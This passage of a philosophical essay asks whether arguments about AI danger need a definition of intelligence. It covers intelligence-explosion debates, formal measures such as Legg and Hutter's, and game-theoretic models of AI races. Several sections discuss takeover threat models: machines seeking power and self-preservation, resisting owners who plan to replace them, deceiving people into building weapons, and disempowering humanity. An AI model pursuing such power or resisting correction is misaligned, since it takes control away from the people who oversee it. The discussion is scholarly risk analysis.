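Even if G amplifies itself at first, each generation may improve on the last by less. Chalmers considered the possibility that a 10 percent gain would lead to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the gains keep halving in this way, the total gain never passes about 21 percent, however many generations there are:

| Generations | G with steady 10% gains | G with gains that halve |
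|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 50 | about 11,739 | about 121.4 |

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his original argument rules out such a series, because a machine counts as the next in the chain only if it improves on its creator by at least a fixed amount. This answers McDermott's point about the logic, but whether each machine could improve by that much is an engineering question that no definition can settle.

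Growth that has a limit can still be dangerous if the limit is high, so how quickly returns diminish matters more than whether they do. If the gains start at 10 percent and each is 95 percent of the one before, G ends up at about seven times its original level. Muehlhauser (2012) likewise wrote that an explosion need not be unlimited, and that a program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people.

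Thorstad gives several reasons to expect these returns to diminish quickly. One is that good ideas become harder to find, just as the fish left in a pond are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen, so keeping up that pace took far more money and labor. Thorstad argues that machines doing the research would meet the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher.

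Bottlenecks are another reason. If a program can speed up nine-tenths of its work without limit but cannot speed up the rest, it can become at most ten times faster. Machines would also need things that take time to build, such as mines, factories and power stations.

Chalmers expected improvements of 10 percent to lead to breakthroughs, and therefore to later gains of more than 10 percent. He also argued that even a limited increase in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if the machines ran much faster than people. Thorstad's examples don't refute Chalmers, since drug research and chipmaking are only partly like AI design. But they do mean that anyone who predicts that the gains will continue through dozens of generations has to show why.

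### When a forecast has to name its measure

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept, and he notes that Chalmers may have found a way to do without it. He asks people to say what they mean by intelligence only when they make a very large claim, such as that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so this claim would imply that computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He argues that anyone who believes this must explain in what sense it is true, and why an increase in intelligence in that sense would bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines.

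He finds it more plausible that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. For example, researchers found that chess and Go programs used exponentially more computing power over the years while their ratings rose only linearly. The same pattern appeared in weather prediction and protein folding.

Chalmers's point about rescaling applies to this evidence. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points corresponds to an expected score of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten each time, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Both descriptions are correct, which makes Thorstad's demand more pressing, because "33 million times more intelligent" and "improving in a straight line" mean nothing until someone specifies the quantity being measured.

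People who doubt the danger can also argue without the word "intelligence". Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complained that Bostrom never gave a measurable definition of intelligence. Benthall instead examined prediction, a narrow task that matters for almost any goal. Bostrom had proposed that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to the system's ability and resistance stays the same, growth is exponential. Benthall showed that if resistance also rises in proportion to ability, growth is linear.

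He then asked how a system could become better at prediction by changing only itself. It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations were perfect, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could not intelligently choose better starting assumptions, because by definition those are what it has before it learns anything. Any further improvement would require better data, which it would have to get by interacting with the world. Benthall concluded that an explosion through self-modification alone is very unlikely. This conclusion is narrower than his title suggests, since a system that could buy chips and run experiments would not be confined to self-modification. He recognized that much then depends on how hard it is to obtain hardware and data.

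### From G to H

Programming ability, as a form of G, adds to the danger because it might bring other abilities with it, such as the ability to plan a military campaign or make weapons. Most of these other abilities do not amplify themselves. For example, being better at winning arguments does not make a machine better at building machines that win arguments. Such abilities will grow explosively only if they are correlated with something that does amplify itself, and Chalmers regarded the extent of this correlation as an open question. Correlations found among people may not hold for machines, which have very different designs.

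He did find a way to make the argument rely on a weaker assumption. A system with a lot of G doesn't need to have H itself if it can create a system that has H. For example, the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten him themselves. If design ability works like this in general, a machine that can only write software could still create systems with many other abilities.

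The strength of the link between G and H matters as much as its existence. Chalmers gave the example of H increasing a hundredfold only when G increases a thousandfold. If G grows 10 percent per generation, that takes 73 generations, against 49 if the two rise in proportion. His second premise also allows a much weaker link, such as H rising by one unit each time G doubles. Raising H from 1 to 100 would then take 99 doublings of G, or about 720 generations. The premise would still be true, but the explosion in H might never matter.

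A machine may also face obstacles that design skill can't remove. It might work out how to make a weapon but have no way to get the materials. The danger to people depends on the machine's power, which in this case is low despite its high capability.

### What a conflict between people and machines requires

For people and machines to come into conflict, they need goals that cannot all be met and the means to hurt each other. Farmers and locusts meet both conditions, and we can see that they are fighting over the same crop without comparing their intelligence. A machine that counts grains of sand has no goal that conflicts with ours unless it needs a beach or a power supply that we are using. If only the machine can do harm, the second condition is not met, and "conflict" may be the wrong word.

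Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, examine an argument for existential risk based on power. Its premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. This avoids the dispute over what intelligence means, but the argument depends heavily on the second premise. The philosopher Rory Svarc objected that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since countries have conflicting goals all the time and most of them survive.

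In their responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept the general point but doubt that it applies. Countries are at peace partly because each fears the damage the other could do, which requires them to be roughly comparable in power. People might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful machine. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a period of thousands of years, over which even countries might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

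Svarc also questioned how far machines would go in seeking power. The usual argument is that machines with very different goals will all seek power and self-preservation, because both are useful for almost any goal. He replied that a machine might seek power, but not strongly enough to wipe anyone out. Cappelen and colleagues agree that the force of the argument is still unsettled. They suggest that it depends partly on how people treat the machines, since a system has more to gain from resisting owners who keep taking the products of its work and plan to destroy and replace it. People could change how they treat the system without deciding whether it was intelligent.

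The economist Robin Hanson proposed handling the conflict through bargaining. He compared it with the conflict between generations, in which the old want to keep power and the young want to take it, and suggested legal contracts that pay the young to remain loyal. Chalmers objected that people may not have enough to offer machines that are far more powerful, and that such machines may see little reason to respect human law. He noted that, even if the machines' values were much like ours, the history of contact between invading and indigenous societies suggests people could not be certain of having enough to offer or of the machines respecting human law.

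Bargaining looks more promising if there are many powerful machines and some of them share human goals. Cappelen and colleagues offer a simple model. Suppose, for illustration, that a powerful machine has a one in five chance of sharing our goals. If there is only one such machine, humanity has a one in five chance of surviving. If there are many, about a fifth of them will share our goals, and if they all bargain according to their strength, that fifth will get about a fifth of the world's resources. Most people would rather have a fifth of the resources for certain than a one in five chance of getting them all.

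But the model assumes that the machines bargain, and they might fight instead. It might also be easy for hostile machines to destroy humanity even while friendly ones existed. And if making a machine share our goals also makes it less capable, the friendly machines will bargain from a weaker position. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say whether one powerful machine or many would be safer. Finding out would require knowing the machines' goals and relative power, which a ranking by intelligence would only partly reveal.

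### Danger without superintelligence

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out three conditions under which an AI system would be worth worrying about. The system has advanced capability, meaning that it outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power today, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, using a model of the world. It also has strategic awareness, meaning that its model of the world includes what it would gain by having power over people. A chess program meets none of these conditions. Superintelligence is not required, so a system that meets all three might still be worse than a child at some tasks, such as telling jokes.

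Meeting the conditions does not make a system hostile or strong enough to win. Thorstad welcomes arguments that don't rely on an intelligence explosion, but thinks they have more to prove. If machines improve slowly, rivals have time to compete with them and people have time to react. And if the machines have only ordinary kinds of power, such as money, hacking ability and access to weapons, someone has to show how these together could end humanity. Thorstad notes that even an attempt to kill everyone with every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short. He thinks Carlsmith doesn't argue at enough length that machines with such powers could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that AI agents can have one of these powers, which is far from having enough of them to disempower humanity.

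John Sotos, a physician and retired Air Force colonel, thinks the attention to superintelligence is a mistake. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he separates a "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories and words. A mind needs peripheral systems to hurt anyone, and if they are powerful, even a modest mind can kill on a vast scale. Snakes have tiny brains but kill about a hundred thousand people a year. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but he killed a million people in 1937 and 1938 through the Soviet security apparatus, which he could not have done in Switzerland.

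Sotos worries more about a malicious person with "savant" software, which far outperforms people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that designs a deadly microbe and tricks people into making it. Sotos replies that people could design and make such a microbe themselves with software that is good only at biology. This software must come before superintelligence or along with it, since a superintelligence has to be good at biology too.

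He tries to quantify the comparison. Let N be the number of people who could each end civilization, and P the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilization survives for t years is (1 − P) raised to the power Nt. With 3,000 such people and a P of one in a million, that chance falls to a half after 231 years. Adding one more person, or a superintelligence no more dangerous than one person, makes it reach a half 28 days sooner.

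The result depends heavily on the assumption that the superintelligence is no more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5 percent chance of ending civilization each year, which he treats as equivalent to adding 50,000 dangerous people. Under his formula, adding this machine to the original 3,000 people cuts the 231 years to about 13. He answers that a world with 50,000 such people is nearer and more likely than murderous software. That may be true, but it is a forecast about biotechnology, and the formula does not support it.

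Others also locate the danger in something other than superintelligence. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, argues that people who find a rogue machine implausible are wrong to dismiss the whole risk, because the fundamental danger is the power that such technology would give to anyone. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) considers how narrow AI could lead indirectly to catastrophe. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that some risks, such as loss of control, depend on AGI, but argues that many serious ones do not. It adds that because AGI has no agreed definition, people seem unable to say what they are worried about, which makes their concerns easy to dismiss.

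Concerns about narrow systems are harder to dismiss in this way because the systems and the harm can be named. They also suggest different precautions. Sotos wants to make the peripheral systems safer, as the United States has tried to do with controls against unauthorized nuclear launches. Even a superintelligence would need time to obtain equipment it didn't already have, and people might stop it in the meantime. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to make a dangerous sequence, and it doesn't first have to decide whether the software that designed the sequence was intelligent.

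## The view that achieving goals is definition enough

Anyone who replaces the word "intelligence" with a list of dangerous abilities may leave out one that nobody has thought of. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, need no list because they define intelligence by its results, as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent can be a person, an animal or a program. A statement signed by 52 experts mentions reasoning, planning and abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and of any others that work as well, including some that people may lack. Their definition leaves out the ability to reflect on goals, which Müller and Cannon count as part of general intelligence.

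The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for a person in conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. Such a machine seems unintelligent. Legg and Hutter answer that if it succeeded in enough environments, they would not care how it did so. Calling such a machine intelligent may be a strange use of the word, but an army that looked up every maneuver in a table would be as dangerous as one that worked them out.

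### The formula

Legg and Hutter express the definition mathematically as an exchange between an agent and an environment. At each turn the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will come up heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins the best policy is to always guess one head, but an intelligent agent would change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, so a tester can set it any task by changing what earns the reward, much as people train dogs with treats.

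The agent's intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score, π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. The score is a weighted sum (Σ) of the agent's expected rewards in every environment that a computer could in principle generate. An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its shortest program.

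The environments need weights because there are infinitely many of them, and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but we would not think someone clever for choosing it.

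The chess computer Deep Blue has a very low Υ. It gets nearly all the reward in chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and the machine is useless in almost all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. That program plays terrible chess but ranks higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

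### Two agents in two environments

Suppose there are only two environments, whose shortest programs are one bit and three bits long. Their weights are then 0.5 and 0.125. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so its score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.4625. Agent B does worse than A in the first environment and much better in the second.

| Agent | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Υ with weights 0.5 and 0.125 | Υ with weights 0.125 and 0.5 |
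|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.425 | 0.575 |

A is slightly more intelligent with the first set of weights, but B is far more intelligent when we swap the weights. The swap is legitimate because a program's length depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A program that is short on one reference machine may be longer on another.

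The rewards themselves stay the same. If A and B compete in the second environment, B wins under either weighting.

### Whether the more intelligent side wins

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, claim that this definition "measures what matters for control". They argue that if two agents in a shared environment have conflicting goals and one is significantly more intelligent, that one will typically succeed. Machines much more intelligent than people would therefore tend to achieve their goals when those goals conflicted with ours.

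Part of this is true by definition. If someone picks an environment at random, with each one's probability proportional to its weight, the agent with the higher Υ has the higher expected reward.

The rest of the argument is an empirical claim that real conflicts are enough like this lottery. In the toy case, A has the higher score under the first weighting and still loses in the second environment. This problem would remain even if the gap in scores were wider, so it would not be answered by Everitt and colleagues replying that 0.4625 and 0.425 are not significantly different. If A earned 1 and 0 in the two environments and B earned 0 and 1, A would be four times as intelligent by the first weighting and would still lose in the second environment. The outcome depends on the environment in which the agents compete, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov because that environment was chess.

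Real conflicts also take place in complicated environments, which have almost no weight in Υ. If an environment's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, its weight is 1 divided by a number with 302 digits. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text, probably far too few to specify a war or a financial market. An agent could become unbeatable in one such environment without noticeably changing its Υ. A high Υ is still some evidence that an agent will do well in a war, since something that learns quickly in thousands of environments will probably learn quickly in another. But we infer this from experience of which abilities go together, and the formula doesn't guarantee it.

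Legg and Hutter themselves describe a case in which the intelligent choice is fatal. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking, "Yes or no?" If you say yes, he gives you the note, and if you say no, he keeps it. By the 13th note, any intelligent person will say yes every time. But you don't know that he will shoot you if you say yes to the 13th. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. Everitt and colleagues allow for such cases with the word "typically".

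Unequal means are harder to account for. The formula compares two agents in the same environment with the same available actions, but in a war one side may have more soldiers or hold the only bridge. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker player. Everitt and colleagues' claim is therefore most plausible when the two sides start with similar means, or when the more intelligent side has time to acquire what it lacks.

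Υ can also fail to identify a dangerous machine. The formula counts only the rewards that the environment gives out, so a machine that pursued only paperclips and ignored those rewards would get a low score, however good it was at obtaining paperclips. A test based on Υ measures what a system can do only if the system is trying to do what the test rewards.

### Calculating the score and choosing the weights

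Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are offering a definition rather than a test. They compare it with the definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind. No test can check for every pattern, but it would be a mistake to redefine randomness as whatever passes our tests. One could estimate Υ by trying an agent in a large sample of environments, although Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test is not straightforward. The related C-Test replaces K with a computable measure that also accounts for running time. One sample question is which letter comes after a, d, g, j (the answer is m). But the C-Test measures only the ability to spot patterns, and an agent in the world also has to act.

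The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem because better estimates would not solve it. Any reference machine can imitate any other with a translator program, so switching machines changes K by at most the translator's length. But each bit of change in K doubles or halves a weight, so ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. The swap in the toy case needs only two bits. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple.

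Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given the weights. AIXI has the highest possible Υ if it and the measure use the same reference machine, but it can score very low if they use different ones. Suppose AIXI's first action is to turn left. We can describe an environment in which turning left brings no reward ever again and any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. If the measure uses a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and an agent that starts in any other way scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter used a similar method to find reference machines on which an agent that does nothing comes as close as we like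 to the highest score.

Such machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call two of their own unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory rule for picking out the natural ones. One could accept a machine only if it needs just a short translator to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle behind the weights.

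A badly chosen reference machine can also stop AIXI from ever learning to act well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making the agent explore more helps, but this doesn't tell us which weights to use when we compare two agents.

Leike and Hutter proved that, across all the environments a computer could generate, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. This rules out one way of ranking agents without giving environments weights. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards what the first does and punishes what the second does. In a casino that pays out only on red, someone who always bets on red will beat the best gambler in the world if the gambler tries black first. "Better at everything" therefore makes sense only for a limited range of environments, such as the domains of interest in Bostrom's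 definition of superintelligence.

These results undermine Υ as a universal scale, but they weaken warnings about AI much less. V, a system's expected success in a single environment, doesn't depend on a reference machine. Someone who wants to know whether a system could take over a power grid can therefore leave out the sum and estimate V for that environment, including the access the system would have and the people who would oppose it.

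### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a different measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), based on how unlikely an agent's success would be if nothing were aiming at it. We rank the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total. The negative base-2 logarithm of this fraction is the agent's optimization power in bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so its optimization power is −log<sub>2</sub>(2/8), or 2 bits. A one-in-a-million success corresponds to about 20 bits.

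Counting outcomes in this way treats them all as equally likely by default. If one of the best two would have happened half the time anyway, the same achievement counts as only 1 bit. We therefore need to know the default probabilities, which depend on the surroundings. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first takes far more optimization power, although both are equally easy to press.

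A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which also help people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits of optimization in a single domain. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires an agent to succeed in many domains and use its resources well.

For judging danger, it is partly an advantage that the measure doesn't separate intelligence from wealth and power, because a rich but foolish person who has a missile is more dangerous than a genius who doesn't. But the number of bits doesn't indicate how much harm an outcome does. Putting 30 books in one exact order takes about 108 bits, while it takes only one bit to set a switch that, in Yudkowsky's example, determines whether the world is saved or destroyed.

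### Predicting and steering

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards a chosen outcome. They argue that there is essentially one good way to score predictions, which is by the logarithm of the probability a forecaster assigned to what happened. Using the probability itself as the score would reward false certainty. If the sky has an 80 percent chance of being blue, forecasters who claimed to be certain of blue would average 0.8, while those who honestly said 80 percent would average only 0.68. With the logarithmic score, forecasters who are certain and wrong receive an infinite penalty, and honest forecasters get the best average.

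Steering has no such rule, because it can be directed at different goals. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may both be excellent, whereas forecasters that good will tend to agree if they have the same information. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training a machine to be more capable will make its predictions more accurate without making its goals any better.

Their scoring rule can show who forecast a given set of events better, but not who is the better predictor overall. Someone still has to choose the events, and a system may be better at share prices and worse at weather, which is the problem of weights again. The division between predicting and steering is still useful for thinking about danger, because it separates how well a system steers from where it is going. Stockfish, a chess program, steers superbly, but only on a chessboard. The stock market is good at predicting companies'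 results and has no destination. Even a system that was meant only to predict might not be safe, because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, predicting well can itself require steering. A scientist who wants to predict the result of a physical process may have to design an experiment, and then find stronger magnets when the first ones fail.

Stuart Russell's shorter definition counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. The word "expect" covers the man with the $10 notes, since saying yes was the best choice on the evidence. Russell doesn't add up performance across environments, so he needs no weights, but his definition alone can't rank two machines with different strengths. It does explain why greater intelligence could be bad for us. Everitt and colleagues cite Russell for the warning that machines whose goals differ from ours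 may at some point achieve their goals at the expense of ours.

### Learning a skill and having it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, disagrees with all of these definitions because they measure what a system achieves. He argues that developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, since nobody is born knowing chess and learning it takes general ability. We cannot infer the same about a machine that acquired its skill in another way.

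He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalize. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of programs, as Legg and Hutter do. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and the untrained system already contains enough to reduce the information still needed to 400 bits. Its starting knowledge then accounts for 60 percent of the solution. Chollet illustrates generalization with a program that has to label points on a line, given that the point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true. The rule "true if greater than zero" fits both points but fails if the next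 one, at −0.1, is also true. A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. That program is longer, and Chollet argues that being ready for new situations requires the extra length.

He also rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every possible mind on one absolute scale. People are good at finding their way around in two dimensions but very bad at it in four, so even human intelligence is specialized, and any measure has to specify a range of tasks. He recommends the tasks that matter to people. He presents his definition as useful for guiding research, not as the only true one.

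Some later writers find the emphasis on learning attractive. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that people call children gifted for learning fast, and not for being walking encyclopedias. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the definition can become too narrow in practice, if tests of it measure only a talent for one kind of abstract puzzle. (Chollet devised such puzzles, and AI systems' results on them come later.)

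Chollet's measure is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is today. Suppose one program learns to break into a hospital's computers from ten examples and another needs ten million. The first is far more intelligent by his definition, but once both have learned, the hospital has equal reason to fear them. Even a system that has stopped learning can still use what it has learned. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) likewise separates intelligence from efficiency at learning, which it measures by the useful structure a system gains for each unit of energy it dissipates. That efficiency falls to zero when a system stops learning, but its intelligence does not.

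Speed of learning matters more for what a system could do later. If the hospital replaces its software, the program that needs ten examples may break in again within a day, while the other has to find another ten million examples. An attack that lasts an afternoon depends on the skills the attacker already has, but in a conflict that lasts years against defenders who keep changing their methods, the faster learner has an advantage that a test of present skill could miss.

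## The view that agreements, laws and forecasts need a definition even if the danger does not

None of these definitions is generally accepted, and companies and governments are already competing to build the machines without one. According to the fourth view, people can fight over something they cannot define, but they need a rule for what everyone must stop doing if they want to end the fight, and a rule for what counts as the machines' arrival if they want to predict it.

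### What a race requires

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, meaning its skill at building AI and not the intelligence of what it builds. It also chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

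A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). The higher μ is, the more skill matters and the less a team gains by cutting corners.

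Suppose there are two teams, e and μ are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If one team lowers its precautions by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth s to that team, so it gains 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, so it also loses 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss as long as s is above 0.5. Both teams therefore cut their precautions to 0.5, where neither can do better by changing its own level (a Nash equilibrium), and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = μ/(en), or full precautions if that is 1 or more.

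This calculation does not include the machine's intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be very powerful and transformative, but this affects the teams only through what they expect to win or lose. Teams that were wrong about the machine would take the same risks if they expected the same gains and losses.

Countries racing to build AGI don't even need to agree on how large the prize is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. Each country would most like to race while its rival holds back. Its second choice is for both to hold back, its third is for both to race, and its last is to hold back alone. Both therefore race and get their third choice. According to the paper, the numbers in its tables shouldn't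 be given much weight beyond their order. In Stevens's terms, the racers need only an ordinal scale, which they use to rank outcomes rather than machines.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this ranking. They argue that racing adds to the risks, that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think, and that it makes rivals more likely to race. If they convinced the governments involved, the race might end without anyone defining AGI.

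A race needs some way to tell who is moving faster. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which a team must complete a number of development steps, W, to achieve supremacy in some field. The model works the same way whatever those steps are. Safe developers move at speed 1 and incur an extra cost, while unsafe ones move faster. If W is 90 and the unsafe speed is 1.5, the unsafe team finishes in 60 rounds and the safe one in 90.

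People behave in much the same way when the race is only a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more money right away, but it added to a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The experimenters attribute the unsafe choices partly to early habits, the opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind, not only to people's taste for risk. A game with small stakes is weak evidence about how governments behave, but it shows that the pressure to cut corners can arise without any real AI.

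President Trump expressed the necessary belief on the day he signed the order that renamed AI: "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). He added that there would probably be no second place. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that within a week he had put Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of the force. At that point, his science adviser still had most of his 60 days left to propose a definition of the term.

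### When it is dangerous to know who is ahead

One might expect better measurement to make a race safer. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues it does the opposite. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
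|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble that it wouldn't have if it didn't know its own capability. When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on the gap between the two best teams. The leader takes just enough risk that overtaking isn't worth it for the runner-up. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's precautions are only 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can take full precautions. A benchmark that showed two companies almost level could therefore make both more reckless, even if it measured their progress perfectly.

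In this simplified model, the teams choose their precautions once, learn nothing along the way, and can't make deals. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret can interfere with building the trust that teams need to reach agreements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder. So the result is a reason to be careful about publishing league tables during a race, but it doesn't show that ignorance is better in general.

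### A war over machines that nobody has built

In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis predicts a war over whether to build ultra-intelligent machines, which he calls "artilects", short for artificial intellects. De Garis, a computer scientist who was then directing an artificial brain project in China, had been writing about the moral dilemmas of such machines since *The 21st. Century Artilect*, which he wrote in 1989. He expects humanity to divide into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who want to prevent it. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects themselves by adding parts to their brains. He predicts that late in this century the Terrans will attack before it is too late, the Cosmists will be ready for them, and the war will kill billions.

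The Cosmists' motives are close to religious. They feel that they are building gods, and human concerns look petty to them beside a universe billions of years old. The Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the whole species, because they fear that artilects would come to regard people as pests. Neither side has to define intelligence to hold these views, and in de Garis's account the debate starts before anyone can. He expects an "intelligence theory", which would explain why some people are smarter than others and why humans are smarter than apes, only after neuroscientists have worked out how the brain produces intelligence.

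De Garis estimates that the brain processes 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second, based on about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 10<sup>4</sup> connections each, and up to 10 bits per second per connection. He calculates that a handheld artilect could manage 10<sup>40</sup>, or a trillion trillion times as many. But these figures measure processing speed, and he notes that the fastest supercomputers of the time were close to the brain's speed and still far from intelligent by human standards.

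His audiences didn't need a better measure to take sides. At the end of his talks, he asked them to vote on whether humanity should build godlike machines that might decide to wipe it out. The results usually fell between 60-40 in favor and 60-40 against.

The story is weak as a forecast. De Garis gets his death toll by extending a line through the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. He also expected computers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020, so that a handheld device could hold a trillion trillion bits, and no such device exists. The story is still useful because it shows that the Terrans can hate artilects without a definition but can't decide when to attack without some way of telling how close the Cosmists are to building one. They could attack too early and kill millions of people to stop a machine that was never going to work, or wait too long and lose.

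### A promise needs something to check

People who want to end a race peacefully have the same problem. Suppose the two teams in the first example (with e and μ at 1) promise each other to take full precautions. Each then has an average payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.25 when they race, so both would like the promise to hold. But if one team secretly lowers its precautions to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its average payoff rises to about 0.54, while the honest team's payoff falls to about 0.41. Each team therefore has a reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating, unless they can inspect each other's precautions.

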